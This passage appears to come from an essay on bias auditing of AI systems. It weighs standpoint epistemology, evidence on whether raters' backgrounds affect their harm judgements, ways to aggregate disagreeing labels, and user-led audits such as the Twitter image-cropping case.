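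Toole thinks a standpoint adds something beyond these advantages of position, and compares reaching one to training as a doctor. The equivalent training is consciousness-raising, in which people meet, describe their experiences, look for what they have in common and find words for it. One such word is "colourism", the preference for lighter skin among people of the same race. Someone who knows the concept is more likely to notice that magazines feature light-skinned Black actresses more often than dark-skinned ones. An auditor who knows it might count the Black women an image generator draws and also check their skin tones.

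The comparison with doctors is weak in one respect, because exams and patient outcomes provide a check on what doctors have learned, while a consciousness-raising group has no comparable check on whether its members have learned to see discrimination accurately or only to see it more often. Toole acknowledges that it is difficult to say who has achieved a standpoint.

A related objection, the bias paradox, is that if everyone's knowledge depends on their social position, nobody seems to have a neutral position from which to judge that one group's knowledge is better than another's. Philosophers have offered several replies, but an auditor may not need any of them, because two people with very different backgrounds can agree in advance that selection rates will settle a claim about a hiring tool, and then check the rates.

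The philosopher Lidal Dror accepts that oppressed people tend to know more about oppression, because they have more of the relevant experiences, stronger incentives to think about them and a network of other people who have had them. But Dror argues that this is only a tendency, since some members of an oppressed group lack these advantages and some outsiders acquire them. Dror suggests that social scientists and historians are best placed to understand social marginalisation, because they can study it systematically (quoted in Walter and Mossner, 2026, *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*).

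*Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post on the ethics of inquiry, draws a practical rule from this. An inquirer who knows only that one of two possible informants belongs to an oppressed group should ask that one. If the inquirer also knows what each has been through, what reasons they have to pay attention and whom they talk to, the choice should rest mainly on those details. For instance, two people may belong to the same racial minority, but one may have suffered discrimination while the other grew up rich enough to avoid it.

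A hypothetical example shows how much it could matter whether an auditor chooses judges by experience or by group membership. Suppose that 20% of a city's residents belong to a minority, and an auditor needs people who can tell whether a chatbot's remarks about that minority are insulting. Suppose also that 60% of the minority have long experience of such remarks, as do 10% of the majority, through marriage, friendship or work. Among people with this experience, 90% can tell, compared with 15% of everyone else. A randomly chosen member of the minority would then have a 60% chance of being a competent judge, and a member of the majority a 22.5% chance. Someone chosen for their experience would have a 90% chance, and 60% of the people chosen this way would still come from the minority.

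An auditor can ask potential raters about their experience, such as which forums they read, as well as their ethnicity. But questions about experience can be intrusive, and the answers are hard to verify. When an auditor cannot ask them, group membership remains a useful proxy for experience.

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, apply standpoint theory to the teams that build AI systems. They treat the advantage of lived experience as something to establish case by case, and cite biomedical and social research that supports it. They also describe a benefit of mixed teams that does not depend on lived experience. People who look alike tend to assume they know the same things, so they share less of what they know and hesitate to disagree. In a mixed team, people expect differences and share more, even if the differences turn out not to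 exist. So if a mixed audit team finds more problems, the reason may not be its members' experience of discrimination.

### Whether outsiders can learn it

The argument for including members assumes only that outsiders seldom acquire the relevant knowledge. Some people go further and hold that outsiders cannot acquire it. Tilton calls this the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge) and shows that it follows from two premises:

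1. Only members of an oppressed group can achieve that group's standpoint.
2. People without the standpoint face strong, substantive limits on what they can know.
3. Therefore, people outside the group face strong, substantive limits on what they can know about its oppression.

"Strong" means that they cannot escape the limits by trying harder, and "substantive" means that the limits concern important matters. Tilton finds the attitude in *Down Girl*, a book about misogyny by the philosopher Kate Manne. Manne concentrated on straight white women, explaining that, given her own privileged position, she would inevitably get anything beyond that badly wrong.

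Tilton rejects the first premise and gives a counterexample. In 1975 Susan Brownmiller, a white feminist, argued that rape was a means of social control. But she also drew on the myth that Black men are more likely to be rapists, as Angela Davis later pointed out. In 1972 Gerda Lerner had already criticised the myth and explained how it was used against Black women as well. Lerner was also white, so Brownmiller's race did not make her mistake inevitable. However, Lerner wrote that Black women had seen the connection very clearly and had been among the first to fight lynching. Her example shows that an outsider can understand a form of oppression, but it hardly suggests that she could have done so without Black women.

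Tilton also thinks the thesis is politically harmful because it gives people an excuse for ignorance. Nobody can fairly blame people for not knowing what they could not have known. If the thesis were true, an AI company with no Dalit employees would have a good defence for failing to recognise caste bias in its product. The thesis would also leave all the work of understanding oppression to the people who suffer most from it.

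Walter and Mossner answer that a claim can be true even if it has bad consequences. They are right, so the objection about excuses cannot refute the thesis by itself. Lerner's example counts more strongly against it.

A standpoint theorist could also try to avoid the conclusion by keeping the rule that only members can have a standpoint but saying that the benefits of having one are small. Tilton replies that standpoints would then hardly be worth the effort theorists say they take. Or the theorist could say that outsiders can reach the same understanding but that it shouldn't be called a "standpoint". Tilton thinks this would make the word arbitrary, since it would no longer mark any difference in what people know.

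Walter and Mossner defend a narrower version of the view Tilton rejects. They agree that outsiders can learn a great deal about oppression, but argue that some knowledge of it involves emotion and that outsiders cannot have it. They mainly argue against a thought experiment by Dror about Jane, a white activist who knows practically every descriptive fact about racism in the United States. Jane does not know how it feels to be Black, but Dror argues that this hardly affects her understanding of how racism works, because most claims about oppression concern how people are treated, and their truth does not depend on feelings.

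Walter and Mossner reply with the example of sexual harassment. Whether a remark is harassment or flirtation depends partly on how its target experiences it. Someone who has never experienced harassment can learn from others that groping and catcalling count, and can add each new case to a checklist. But they may then hear remarks that aren't on the list, such as a man telling a woman that she has a nice smile and should use it more, or a senior woman telling a junior colleague at a team lunch that with lips like hers she could get away with anything. Walter and Mossner think that people who have lived with harassment can recognise such remarks as parts of a pattern, while an outsider has to wait for someone to explain each one.

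The better view for an audit may depend on the type of harm. For allocative harm, Dror seems to be right. A hiring tool that selects Dalits far less often than other applicants disadvantages them regardless of how anyone feels about it. Representational harm is closer to harassment, because a sentence can demean someone through an association that no rule mentions. A list of known stereotypes has the same weakness as the outsider's checklist.

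But Walter and Mossner do not test whether people with experience of harassment judge new cases better than well-informed people without it. They also accept that members of a group can disagree about whether a remark is a microaggression. Their case is therefore stronger as an explanation of why checklists fail than as proof that an outsider can never learn to judge cases without one. They concede that their view differs very little from Tilton's in practice. On either view, an auditor who lacks the experience should ask people who have it.

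### What an outsider would have to do

Tilton's fairly modest list of what an outsider should do includes reading what members of the group have written about oppression, questioning stereotypes of them, talking with them and thinking about how the dominant culture shapes one's assumptions. A standpoint comes in degrees, so someone who does some of this will usually understand more than someone who does none.

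People learning about another group's experience may stop too early. The philosopher Mariana Ortega, whom Tilton discusses, describes white feminists who read and cite women of colour and mean well, but still misunderstand them. They don't notice because they have done the reading. Ortega recommends "world-travelling", an idea from María Lugones, which means taking part in other people's activities, learning their language and listening to their interpretations even when these are very different from one's own. Tilton agrees that meeting people matters, but doubts that everyone has to go this far. World-travelling teaches people what it is like to be someone else, but they can understand how a group is oppressed without knowing that.

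The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have studied a similar problem among scientists. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the work as fluently as the people who do it. A person acquires interactional expertise by talking with specialists for a long time. Reading their papers is not enough, because much of what they know is never written down.

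Collins spent many years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and he learned to talk and judge as they did without ever doing the physics himself. In a test reported in 2006, he and one of these physicists answered the same questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell from the answers which of the two was the physicist. Seven could not decide, and the other two chose Collins.

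Collins, Evans and their colleagues also ran such tests with colour-blind people, who could pass as people with normal colour vision. People with normal vision could not pass as colour-blind. A colour-blind person has heard others talk about colour since childhood, while most people have heard very little about colour blindness. Standpoint theorists would expect the same imbalance between a minority and a majority.

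This research partly supports both sides. An outsider can learn to judge as insiders do without sharing their experience, but needs to spend months or years among them. The researchers who audited YouTube, for example, could make sense of their results in Kyrgyzstan, where they had spent months with families, but not in Algeria, where they had not.

Fluency in conversation may still not be enough for an auditor. An auditor reading a thousand chatbot replies has to notice insults that nobody has asked about, while Collins had to answer questions that someone else had thought of. Conversation also burdens the people doing the explaining. Physicists may enjoy explaining their work to a sociologist, but people who face discrimination are already often asked to explain it. Tilton accepts that well-meaning outsiders will inevitably hurt some of them through insensitivity.

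Most audits are too short for this kind of learning. An auditor with six weeks will usually find it quicker to recruit people who already have the knowledge. An organisation that commissions an audit can also ask what the auditor has done to learn about the group. Tilton notes that it is hard to judge whether a member or an outsider has achieved a standpoint, but much easier to find out whether they have done the work needed to achieve one. An auditor can say how long they lived in a place, which of its languages they speak and who from the community checked their conclusions.

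### The people who get invited

The members of a group who are easiest to recruit are seldom typical of it. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò makes this objection most forcefully in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*. He agrees with much of standpoint theory, including its claims that marginalised people have some advantages in gaining some kinds of knowledge and that research should reflect this. But he objects to how people put the idea into practice when they say they are listening to "the most affected".

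Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, retell an example from Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò. Helen, a freelance journalist who was not Black, was working on a pitch that involved discussing Blackness. She offered it to Táíwò because she had no idea what being Black was like. Táíwò is Black, but he is also a philosophy professor, and Helen could offer him the story because he already moved in social circles like hers. He calls this pattern, in which the benefits of listening to a group go to its most advantaged members, elite capture. In Jacobin's interview *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022), he also complains that this kind of deference caricatures marginalised people and weakens relationships between people working towards the same end.

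Audits of hiring tools are especially likely to consult only people whom the tool did not reject. Suppose a tool rejects 80% of Dalit applicants, and the company asks the Dalit employees it hired through the tool to help audit it. All of them come from the 20% whom the tool accepted. They may know a lot about caste prejudice, but they are less likely than the rejected applicants to have whatever surname, college or employment gap the tool penalises.

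Elite capture is an objection to how people are recruited, and the company could meet it by contacting rejected applicants. These applicants would still not know why the tool rejected them, so the company would have to combine their accounts with its records. It should also talk to more than a few of them, since no single member can speak for a group. Early feminist standpoint theorists sometimes wrote as if all women shared one experience, but women's experiences differ greatly by race and class. Tilton and Toole think the achievement claim helps with this problem, because people can build a shared standpoint by comparing their different experiences.

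Having the right people on an audit team may achieve little if nobody listens to them. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga warn against tokenism and say that mixed teams do better where power is fairly equal and leaders support members of underrepresented groups. Without such support, adding one person from a marginalised group to a team and expecting better results may only set that person up to fail. A junior rater who sees a problem that the lead auditor doesn't needs a way to get it into the report.

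### Evidence and deference

An auditor who has found suitable people must still decide how to use their judgements. One option is deference, which means accepting someone else's judgement without weighing the reasons for it. Tilton and Toole do not object to deferring to climate scientists, since few people have time to learn climate science. They contrast this with "pure" deference, in which a person defers because the truth is supposed to be inaccessible to them. Anyone who believed the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis would have to defer in this way.

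Some philosophers defend a duty to defer. Tilton and Toole discuss an example from Pearlman and Williams, in which a non-binary person says it is harmful to mark gender-neutral toilets with whimsical pictures of mermaids or aliens. Pearlman and Williams think a listener who is not transgender or non-binary should accept the claim even if the speaker gives no reasons, because the speaker has expertise the listener lacks.

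Tilton and Toole object that a listener who simply defers would hold the right opinion without understanding it. If a colleague disagreed, the listener could only say who had told them. They would also be unlikely to recognise the same disrespect in another form. If they made a habit of deferring, they would stop asking questions, which Tilton and Toole call epistemic laziness. People who already do too much of the explaining would then have to do all of it.

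Deference causes similar trouble in an audit. If the auditor writes only "our adviser found this offensive", the developer learns only to change that one output. If the auditor explains the link between pineapples and colonisation in Hawai'i, the developer can look for other outputs with the same fault, and a critic can check the history. Deference also gives no guidance when members disagree, as the teachers in Hawai'i did about the pineapple puzzle and the raters did about reclaimed slurs. The auditor would have to weigh their reasons to choose whom to defer to.

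Tilton and Toole recommend giving members' testimony special weight on subjects where their experience is relevant. If a member says something surprising, the auditor should investigate and ask why they think so, including when the member rejects a view that progressives take for granted. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, similarly argues that the purpose of a standpoint is to interpret marginalised people's beliefs, not to accept them carelessly.

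These arguments about who knows what do not settle who should decide. The Cardiff blog post leaves open whether there are moral reasons for something closer to full deference. For example, Hawaiian teachers might have the right to keep a puzzle out of their classrooms even if an outside historian knew more about pineapples than they did.

An audit team will probably miss some harms if it has no members of the affected group and nobody who has spent a long time learning from them. This argument is weaker than the one for including members in every audit. It is a good reason to seek out people with the relevant experience, but not to treat their first answer as the finding. The Kyrgyz caregivers who blamed YouTube for their children's Russian gave the researchers a question that few outsiders would have thought to ask. If the researchers had deferred to the caregivers, they would have reported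 as fact a suspicion that their own test only partly confirmed.

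## Whether auditors' backgrounds change what they find

If experiencing discrimination gives people knowledge that others lack, audit teams with and without such people should get different results. People from affected groups might notice different problems, rate the same problems as more serious, or judge more accurately which outputs are harmful, and each of these possibilities needs separate evidence.

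Suppose two people review 100 chatbot replies, of which 20 are demeaning. Ana flags 18 of the 20, along with 40 harmless replies. Ben flags 12 of the 20 and only 2 harmless ones. Ana catches more of the demeaning replies and is more severe, but she judges 58 of the 100 replies correctly, while Ben judges 90 correctly. An auditor who wants to miss as few demeaning replies as possible might still prefer Ana, if someone else has time to check what she flags.

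### What people notice

DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, studied how 23 ordinary users look for bias. In an interview, each person searched Google Images for things such as a librarian, a wedding and a beautiful woman while thinking aloud, then tried their own searches. Over the following two weeks, 22 of them sent in 160 reports of possible bias they came across online. Small groups then discussed some of the reports in workshops.

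Participants' own exposure to bias shaped what they looked for. When the researchers asked for a picture of a wedding, a participant in a lesbian relationship typed "lesbian wedding", tired of seeing straight ones. A participant who identified as plus-size thought about body size when looking at pictures of a "group of people". The researchers had chosen the wedding search because the results lacked same-sex couples, but many participants also pointed out that disabled people were missing.

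The exposure could be second-hand. Eleven participants drew on their own identity, eleven on people they knew and twelve on news, films or other media. One searched for "gamer" after talking with a partner about how male the video game community is. Another searched for "maid" because of *The Help*, a film in which Black women work as maids. So someone who has learned about a group from friends or media may try some of the same searches as a member of that group.

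Exposure also misled some participants, who searched for a term because they expected bias and then concluded that they had found it with little or no evidence. One participant decided that the results for "beautiful woman" included every race, while another who did the same search saw nobody with a different skin tone. Only 84 of the 160 reports gave any evidence or suggestion that an algorithm was involved.

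DeVos and colleagues invited people from marginalised groups first, paid them for each report up to a limit, and did not compare them with professional auditors. Their study is good evidence that experience affects where people look, but it can't show that marginalised people find more. It also gives auditors a reason to recruit people with varied experiences, since five people who have lived similar lives may try much the same searches.

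### How severely people rate the same outputs

*Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination* (Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The analysis covers 2,179 people in the United States (the abstract gives 2,197). Each person saw screenshots of three image searches that earlier research had identified as biased, and one harmless search for "flower" or "tree". They rated how harmful the bias was on a seven-point scale. The table gives the share who chose one of the three most harmful ratings.

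| Participants | Only men ("professor style" or "doctor") | Only heterosexual couples ("weddings" or "romantic couples") | Only white people ("babies" or "CEO") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalised gender | 69.1% | 41.6% | 74.5% |
| Other genders | 45.2% | 23.5% | 56.0% |
| Marginalised sexual orientation | 67.1% | 47.2% | 75.9% |
| Other orientations | 56.5% | 27.7% | 61.6% |
| Marginalised race | 54.9% | 27.6% | 62.9% |
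| Other races | 61.6% | 35.2% | 66.2% |

The gaps for gender and sexual orientation remained statistically significant in all three columns after the researchers controlled for other factors. People of marginalised races gave slightly lower ratings, but the difference was significant only for the pictures of couples.

Ratings varied with people's experience as well as their identity. People who reported more everyday discrimination gave higher ratings in all three columns, and so did people with friends or family of a marginalised gender or sexual orientation. Familiarity with algorithms made no significant difference.

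Kingsley and colleagues are unsure why race was different. Some participants excused a lack of women or gay couples if they could see several races. The researchers speculate that news coverage has made people of every race more alert to bias. The study also grouped all marginalised races together, which could hide differences such as those between Black and Asian participants.

The researchers suggest recruiting "allies" who are aware of bias in society, to spare marginalised people some of the work. Their figures only partly support this. People who said they were "not very aware" of such bias gave higher ratings than those who said they were "very aware", although both groups tended to give higher ratings than people who were not aware at all.

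The experiment was meant to test who is more likely to detect bias, but it measured how severe participants judged the bias to be. They did not have to find anything, and the rating scale presupposed a bias. The published models also exclude the pictures of flowers and trees, so they don't show whether the people who gave the highest ratings would have rated harmless pictures just as severely. A man who rated an all-male page of doctors "somewhat unharmful" may have missed the bias or noticed it and not minded.

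Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, found no such differences when they asked about government systems. They recruited 110 people through Prolific and described 13 uses of AI in public services, such as allocating housing, detecting immigration fraud and planning vaccine deliveries. Each participant assessed up to three and rated how risky a mistake would be, from 1 to 5. The ratings depended mostly on the system, averaging 4.3 for immigration fraud detection and 3.1 for software that manages renewable energy.

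The paper reports that no demographic variable predicted the ratings. Its table shows one borderline exception, for people with seven to nine years of education, but one such result among 16 demographic comparisons could easily be due to chance.

This is weak evidence that background makes no difference. The model covered 107 people and used a single yes-or-no variable for belonging to any minority, so a refugee counted the same as someone with unpopular political views. The estimate was also imprecise. It is compatible with minority participants' odds of giving a higher rating being anywhere from about three-quarters lower to a quarter higher than other participants' odds. The question was also about the stakes of a decision, and people from different groups may well agree on those. For example, someone who has never been an immigrant can still see that wrongly accusing a person of immigration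 fraud is serious.

### Evidence from hate speech raters

Developers of hate speech detectors pay thousands of people to label posts, and some record who gave each label. Researchers have used these records to study whether labelers' identities affect their labels, with mixed results.

Several studies have found that raters' judgments vary with their backgrounds. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, cites evidence that raters are more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that age was strongly related to ratings of toxicity, and race to ratings of politeness, but demographics were only weakly related to ratings of chatbot safety. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, concludes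 that identity matters most in socially charged tasks and does not consistently explain differences in tasks such as judging whether two words are similar.

Other studies have found that demographics are a weak predictor of how an individual rater will judge something. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), researchers trained a language model to predict people's ratings and gave it the raters' demographics. For raters the model had not seen before, the demographic information barely improved predictions compared with using the text alone.

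Both sets of findings can be true. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men would call a certain post offensive. That gap is large enough that an audit with only male raters would get a different result from one with only female raters. But someone who used sex to guess an individual's answer would be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An auditor who recruits one woman to supply "the woman's view" would have a 40% chance of choosing someone who disagrees with most women.

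The most thorough recent analysis, *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026), re-examined four English datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive posts. Earlier analyses often ignored that some individuals are stricter than others. If three of twenty older raters mark nearly everything as offensive, older people in general will seem strict. Maurer and colleagues adjusted for each rater's strictness and each post's average rating. No rater characteristic then had a clear effect by itself in the two datasets they analysed whole, including one whose creators had reported effects of gender and age.

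Effects did appear for particular kinds of posts. Hateful words affected older raters' ratings more than younger raters'. In another dataset, women seemed to give higher toxicity ratings than men to posts with slurs related to prostitution. Such a difference can be hard to see in an average. If women rate 50 sexist posts one point higher than men do on a five-point scale, and agree with men about 950 others, the average gap is only 0.05 points.

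Maurer and colleagues recommend that many women of different backgrounds label posts containing slurs aimed at women, while other posts may need no special panel. Their method is designed to shrink small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have missed some real ones. It also produced a misleading result, in which Hindu raters seemed to find posts with slang and misspellings less hateful. The researchers traced this to which posts those raters happened to receive.

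The patterns also varied between samples. The researchers took the dataset with the most raters per post and split its raters into two similar halves who had labelled the same posts. Only about half of the effects appeared in both halves. An auditor who repeated a test with new raters from the same groups could therefore get somewhat different results.

### Whether experience makes people more accurate

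The most direct claim about accuracy comes from Munir and colleagues, who write that people with lived experience label specialised material significantly more accurately than paid crowd workers. They conclude that valid data requires involving people with that experience.

The claim about lived experience rests on a single study, by Wallace and colleagues, which the review describes in two different ways. Earlier, the review cites it as one of three sources for the finding that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers, because volunteers want to do the task and are not rushing to get paid. Volunteers may have less relevant experience than paid workers, so if the study compared these two groups, motivation could explain the result. The claim may still be true, but the review does not establish it.

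Accuracy is hard to study because someone has to decide what the right answers are. Jackson and colleagues asked participants which groups each government system might harm, and compared the answers with the researchers' own list. Participants named 51.6% of the listed groups on average. They usually recognised risks related to race and national origin, but named age in only 43% of the cases where the researchers expected it, and parental status in 29%.

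These figures measure agreement with the researchers' list. For software that evaluates teaching materials, the list contained only parental status, and 29.6% of participants matched it. For housing and vaccines it contained four groups, and everyone matched at least one. Sexual orientation and gender identity were not on the list for any of the 13 systems. A gay participant who knew of housing discrimination and named sexual orientation would have been marked wrong. The paper also does not report whether members of a group were more likely than others to name it, which would help show whether lived experience matters.

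The participants were crowd workers, who might never encounter the systems they assessed. They had passed a short test on AI bias and seen example answers from a fictional social worker called Eric, who cared about housing and jobs. Residents of a city that uses such a system might name more groups or different ones.

Researchers also tend to rely on people with formal qualifications for the answers they treat as correct. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviews 112 machine-learning papers that involved experts and finds that researchers often left "expert" undefined and rarely sought knowledge from outside formal education and professional certification. If credentialed outsiders decide which answers are correct, a member of the group who sees something they missed will look inaccurate.

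Researchers can check some judgments without relying on anyone's opinion. For example, they can measure how well people with intellectual disabilities understand a simplified text by testing them on it. Munir and colleagues cite research in which academic and clinical experts often overestimated how much these readers would understand. This research shows that qualified outsiders can misjudge a group, but not that members would predict each other's comprehension any better.

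### Combining judgements that differ

An auditor often has to turn conflicting ratings into one finding. Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's reply, and 10 of them belong to the group it describes. Eight of those 10 call it demeaning, as do 9 of the other 90.

| Rule | Share who call it demeaning | Verdict if more than half must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater counts equally | 17 of 100, or 17% | Not demeaning |
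| Each group counts equally | Average of 80% and 10%, or 45% | Not demeaning |
| Only the affected group counts | 8 of 10, or 80% | Demeaning |

Each row applies a different rule to the same ratings. The 17% estimates the share of people in a similar pool who would object, which might matter to a company worried about complaints. The 80% estimates the share of the people described who would object, which is closer to what fairness auditors usually want to know. The 45% is a compromise that estimates neither share but keeps the larger group from automatically outvoting the smaller one.

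Giving more weight to a small group also makes the result less stable. Under equal weight per group, one affected rater counts as much as nine others, so if two of the eight changed their minds, the score would fall from 45% to 35%. Eight out of 10 is also a rough estimate of the whole group's view. If the 10 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to more than 90%. An auditor who wants to rely on the group's judgement should recruit more than 10 of its members.

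Few datasets have 100 ratings per item. One dataset that Maurer and colleagues analysed had about four per post. If an auditor picked three of the 100 raters at random, there would be a 73% chance that none came from the affected group, and a 7% chance that at least two would call the reply demeaning. If all three came from the affected group, the chance that at least two would call it demeaning would be 93%.

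### Choosing a jury

In 2022, Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, a way to make this choice explicit. The developer trains a model on labels from many individual raters so that it can estimate how each of them would label a new text. The developer then decides who should sit on the jury, for example six women and six men. The software picks raters who fit the description, predicts their votes and combines the votes into a verdict. Anyone who objects to the verdict can see who was on the jury and ask for a different one.

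With the invented ratings above, a jury of 12 with six members of the affected group would cast an expected 5.4 votes for "demeaning" (six times 0.8, plus six times 0.1). With seven from that group, it would cast 6.1, just over half, so changing one seat changes the expected verdict. For most texts, changing a seat would make no difference because the groups agree. According to Munir and colleagues, changing the jury's composition altered 14% of classifications in Gordon and colleagues' study.

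The 14% shows that the choice of raters matters, but not which jury is right. Jury learning also depends on having labels from real members of the group. *Beyond Demographics* found that models could hardly predict new raters' labels from their demographics, so a developer with no Dalit raters can't create a believable Dalit juror just by specifying the juror's caste. Even with real raters, the jurors' votes are predictions, made without those raters seeing the text.

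### The case for keeping disagreement

An auditor can also report the disagreement instead of reducing it to a single verdict. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that developers discard too much disagreement. They call the problem "perspectival homogenization", which occurs when part of a system's development suppresses relevant disagreement without good reason. A majority vote can eliminate a minority's view, while averaging dilutes it. Recruiting too few people from a group can also suppress its views before anyone votes.

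They argue that this makes systems less fair and less accurate, because the people who are outvoted may know most about the question. They also argue that disagreement is useful for more than matters of taste. On a complex factual question, someone who disagrees may have evidence that the others lack, or prompt them to explain an assumption they had not noticed.

One objection is that much disagreement is noise. Some raters misread the text, get bored or click at random, and an audit that kept every difference would give their answers the same weight as those of someone who recognised an insult. Fazelpour and Fleisher accept that only relevant disagreement is worth keeping. Like the standpoint theorists, they also warn against assuming that anyone who belongs to a group has its standpoint. The two members of the affected group who saw nothing wrong with the reply might have missed a reference,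 or understood it and not cared.

To help tell these cases apart, an auditor can show some raters the same reply again a week later and see how often they contradict themselves. Asking for reasons also helps distinguish someone who knows a word's history from someone who guessed. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend exchanging reasons as well as verdicts, and thinking about who hears whose opinion. For example, raters could judge alone before they talk, so that a confident speaker doesn't sway everyone at the start.

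Discussion can also expose gaps in the evidence. In one of DeVos and colleagues' workshops, a group considered a report that a search for "pretty ear piercings" had returned only pictures of white women. One participant wondered whether the pictures came from a company's advertisement rather than a search. In another workshop, a group examining possible gender bias in YouTube's recommendations asked whether the user had personalised advertising switched on and what they had searched for before.

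For the invented reply, the auditor could report that 8 of 10 raters from the group and 9 of 90 others found it demeaning, and summarise both sides' reasons. A developer or regulator could then apply whichever rule suits the decision. If the audit has to end in a pass or a fail, the auditor should choose the rule in advance, so that nobody can pick between the 17% of all raters and the 80% of raters from the group to get the verdict they want.

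### How to test accuracy

Researchers could settle much of the accuracy question with a controlled comparison that uses outputs labeled independently of the raters. They could write 100 chatbot replies, half about caste in India and half about race in the United States. In each half, 20 replies would contain a demeaning association that historians or courts have documented, and 30 would be harmless. Some harmless replies should look suspicious, to catch raters who flag every mention of a group.

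Dalit raters in India and Black raters in the United States would then judge all 100 replies without knowing how many were demeaning. Each group would be insiders for one half and outsiders for the other, which would help distinguish knowledge from severity. If Dalit raters judged the caste replies better and Black raters judged the replies about American race better, knowledge would probably explain the difference. A group that flagged more replies of both kinds, including harmless ones, would be more severe.

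The study would also need dominant-caste Indians and white Americans. A Brahmin in Delhi may recognise a Dalit surname as easily as a Dalit does, in which case the advantage comes from living in India and not from experience of discrimination. All raters should have the same pay and time, so that motivation can't explain the result.

Researchers cannot randomly assign people a race or caste, but they can give a randomly chosen half of the Dalit raters and half of the Black American raters a short briefing on the other country's history. Suppose the raters judge 50 replies about caste, of which 20 are demeaning and 30 are harmless. Dalit raters flag 16 of the demeaning replies and 6 of the harmless ones, so they are right 80% of the time. Black American raters who did not read the briefing flag 8 demeaning replies and 3 harmless ones, so they are right 70% of the time. If those who read it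 flag 14 demeaning replies and 5 harmless ones, they are right 78% of the time, and most of the Dalit raters' advantage was information that an auditor could have looked up.

The study would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of five percentage points, if individual raters' scores typically vary by about 15 points.

A documented answer key is seriously limited because it leaves out insults that nobody has written down, and lived experience might help most with these. To cover them, researchers could survey a separate sample of several hundred Dalits about each reply and ask the raters to predict the results. If 70% of the sample objected to a reply, a rater who predicted 65% would have judged the group's reaction better than one who predicted 20%, whatever either rater thought of the reply.

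## Audits run by users and communities

If people with the right experience notice harms that auditors miss, one response is to let them run the audit. Researchers, companies and campaigners have tried this in several ways, which differ in how much control the participants have:

| Kind of audit | Who chooses what to test | Who judges the outputs | Who controls the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday audit | Users, when something looks wrong | Users, in public | Users, who publish them |
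| End-user audit with a tool | Users, on a system the tool's makers picked | Users | The developer who receives the reports |
| Bias bounty | The company | Entrants, then the company | The company |
| Workshop | The organisers | Participants | The organisers, who publish them |
| Community-led audit | The affected group, with technical partners | Both | The group, at least in principle |

Whoever controls the findings, the company or agency that runs the system usually decides whether to change it.

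### Everyday audits

People often find bias in software while using it for something else. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) collected 15 cases in which users noticed a problem this way and investigated it. They argue that users can find problems that developers miss even after a long search. In one example, a team spent months looking for gender and racial bias in software that captions images. After release, the team learned from users that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

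The best-known case began in September 2020, when a researcher named Madland tweeted a screenshot of himself and a Black colleague whose face Zoom's video software had failed to recognise. Twitter automatically cropped large pictures for its previews, and the preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. When he flipped the picture to swap their sides, the preview still showed only him.

Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that this was because McConnell's tie was red and Obama's was blue, so a user swapped the ties. The preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background and the contrast, or tried cartoon characters and dogs.

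Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it. After newspapers picked up the story, the company announced it would give users more control and rely less on machine learning to crop pictures. Shen and colleagues describe the announcement but don't report whether previews became fairer afterwards.

Flipping the picture and swapping the ties were sensible tests because each ruled out a rival explanation. But the public saw only the results that people chose to post. Suppose the software picked a face at random, and 1,000 people each tried five pictures that showed a Black person and a white person. About 31 would get the white face all five times, and they would be the most likely to tweet about it. So someone still has to repeat the test on pictures chosen in advance.

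Several researchers have run formal audits after noticing a problem in everyday use. Joy Buolamwini, for example, was working on an engineering project when she found that face analysis software detected her face only when she wore a white mask. She later measured how accurately commercial products classified the gender of people with different skin tones.

The main objection to everyday auditing is that companies can ignore it, and whether they do may depend more on publicity than on evidence. In January 2019, more than a year before Madland's tweet, a user pointed out that Twitter's preview of a picture of two women and two men cut off both women's heads. Few people joined in, and the complaint had little effect. Shen and colleagues suggest, but don't establish, that the Black Lives Matter movement made users more alert to racial bias in 2020.

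Two cases unrelated to social bias show the same mismatch. Small business owners accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. They attracted a lot of attention and filed many lawsuits, which failed for lack of scientific evidence. Users of the travel site Booking.com showed that a hotel with the lowest mark in every category still scored 2.5 out of 10. They got little publicity, but Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1 and let guests choose the overall score. Shen and colleagues think the users' complaints probably contributed.

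### IndieLabel

Everyday auditors judge one output at a time, so they can't easily tell how a system treats a whole subject. To do that for software that moderates comments, a user might have to label thousands of comments. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, built a tool called IndieLabel that cuts the number to about 20. They used it to audit Perspective, the moderation software that scores text for toxicity. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the steps:

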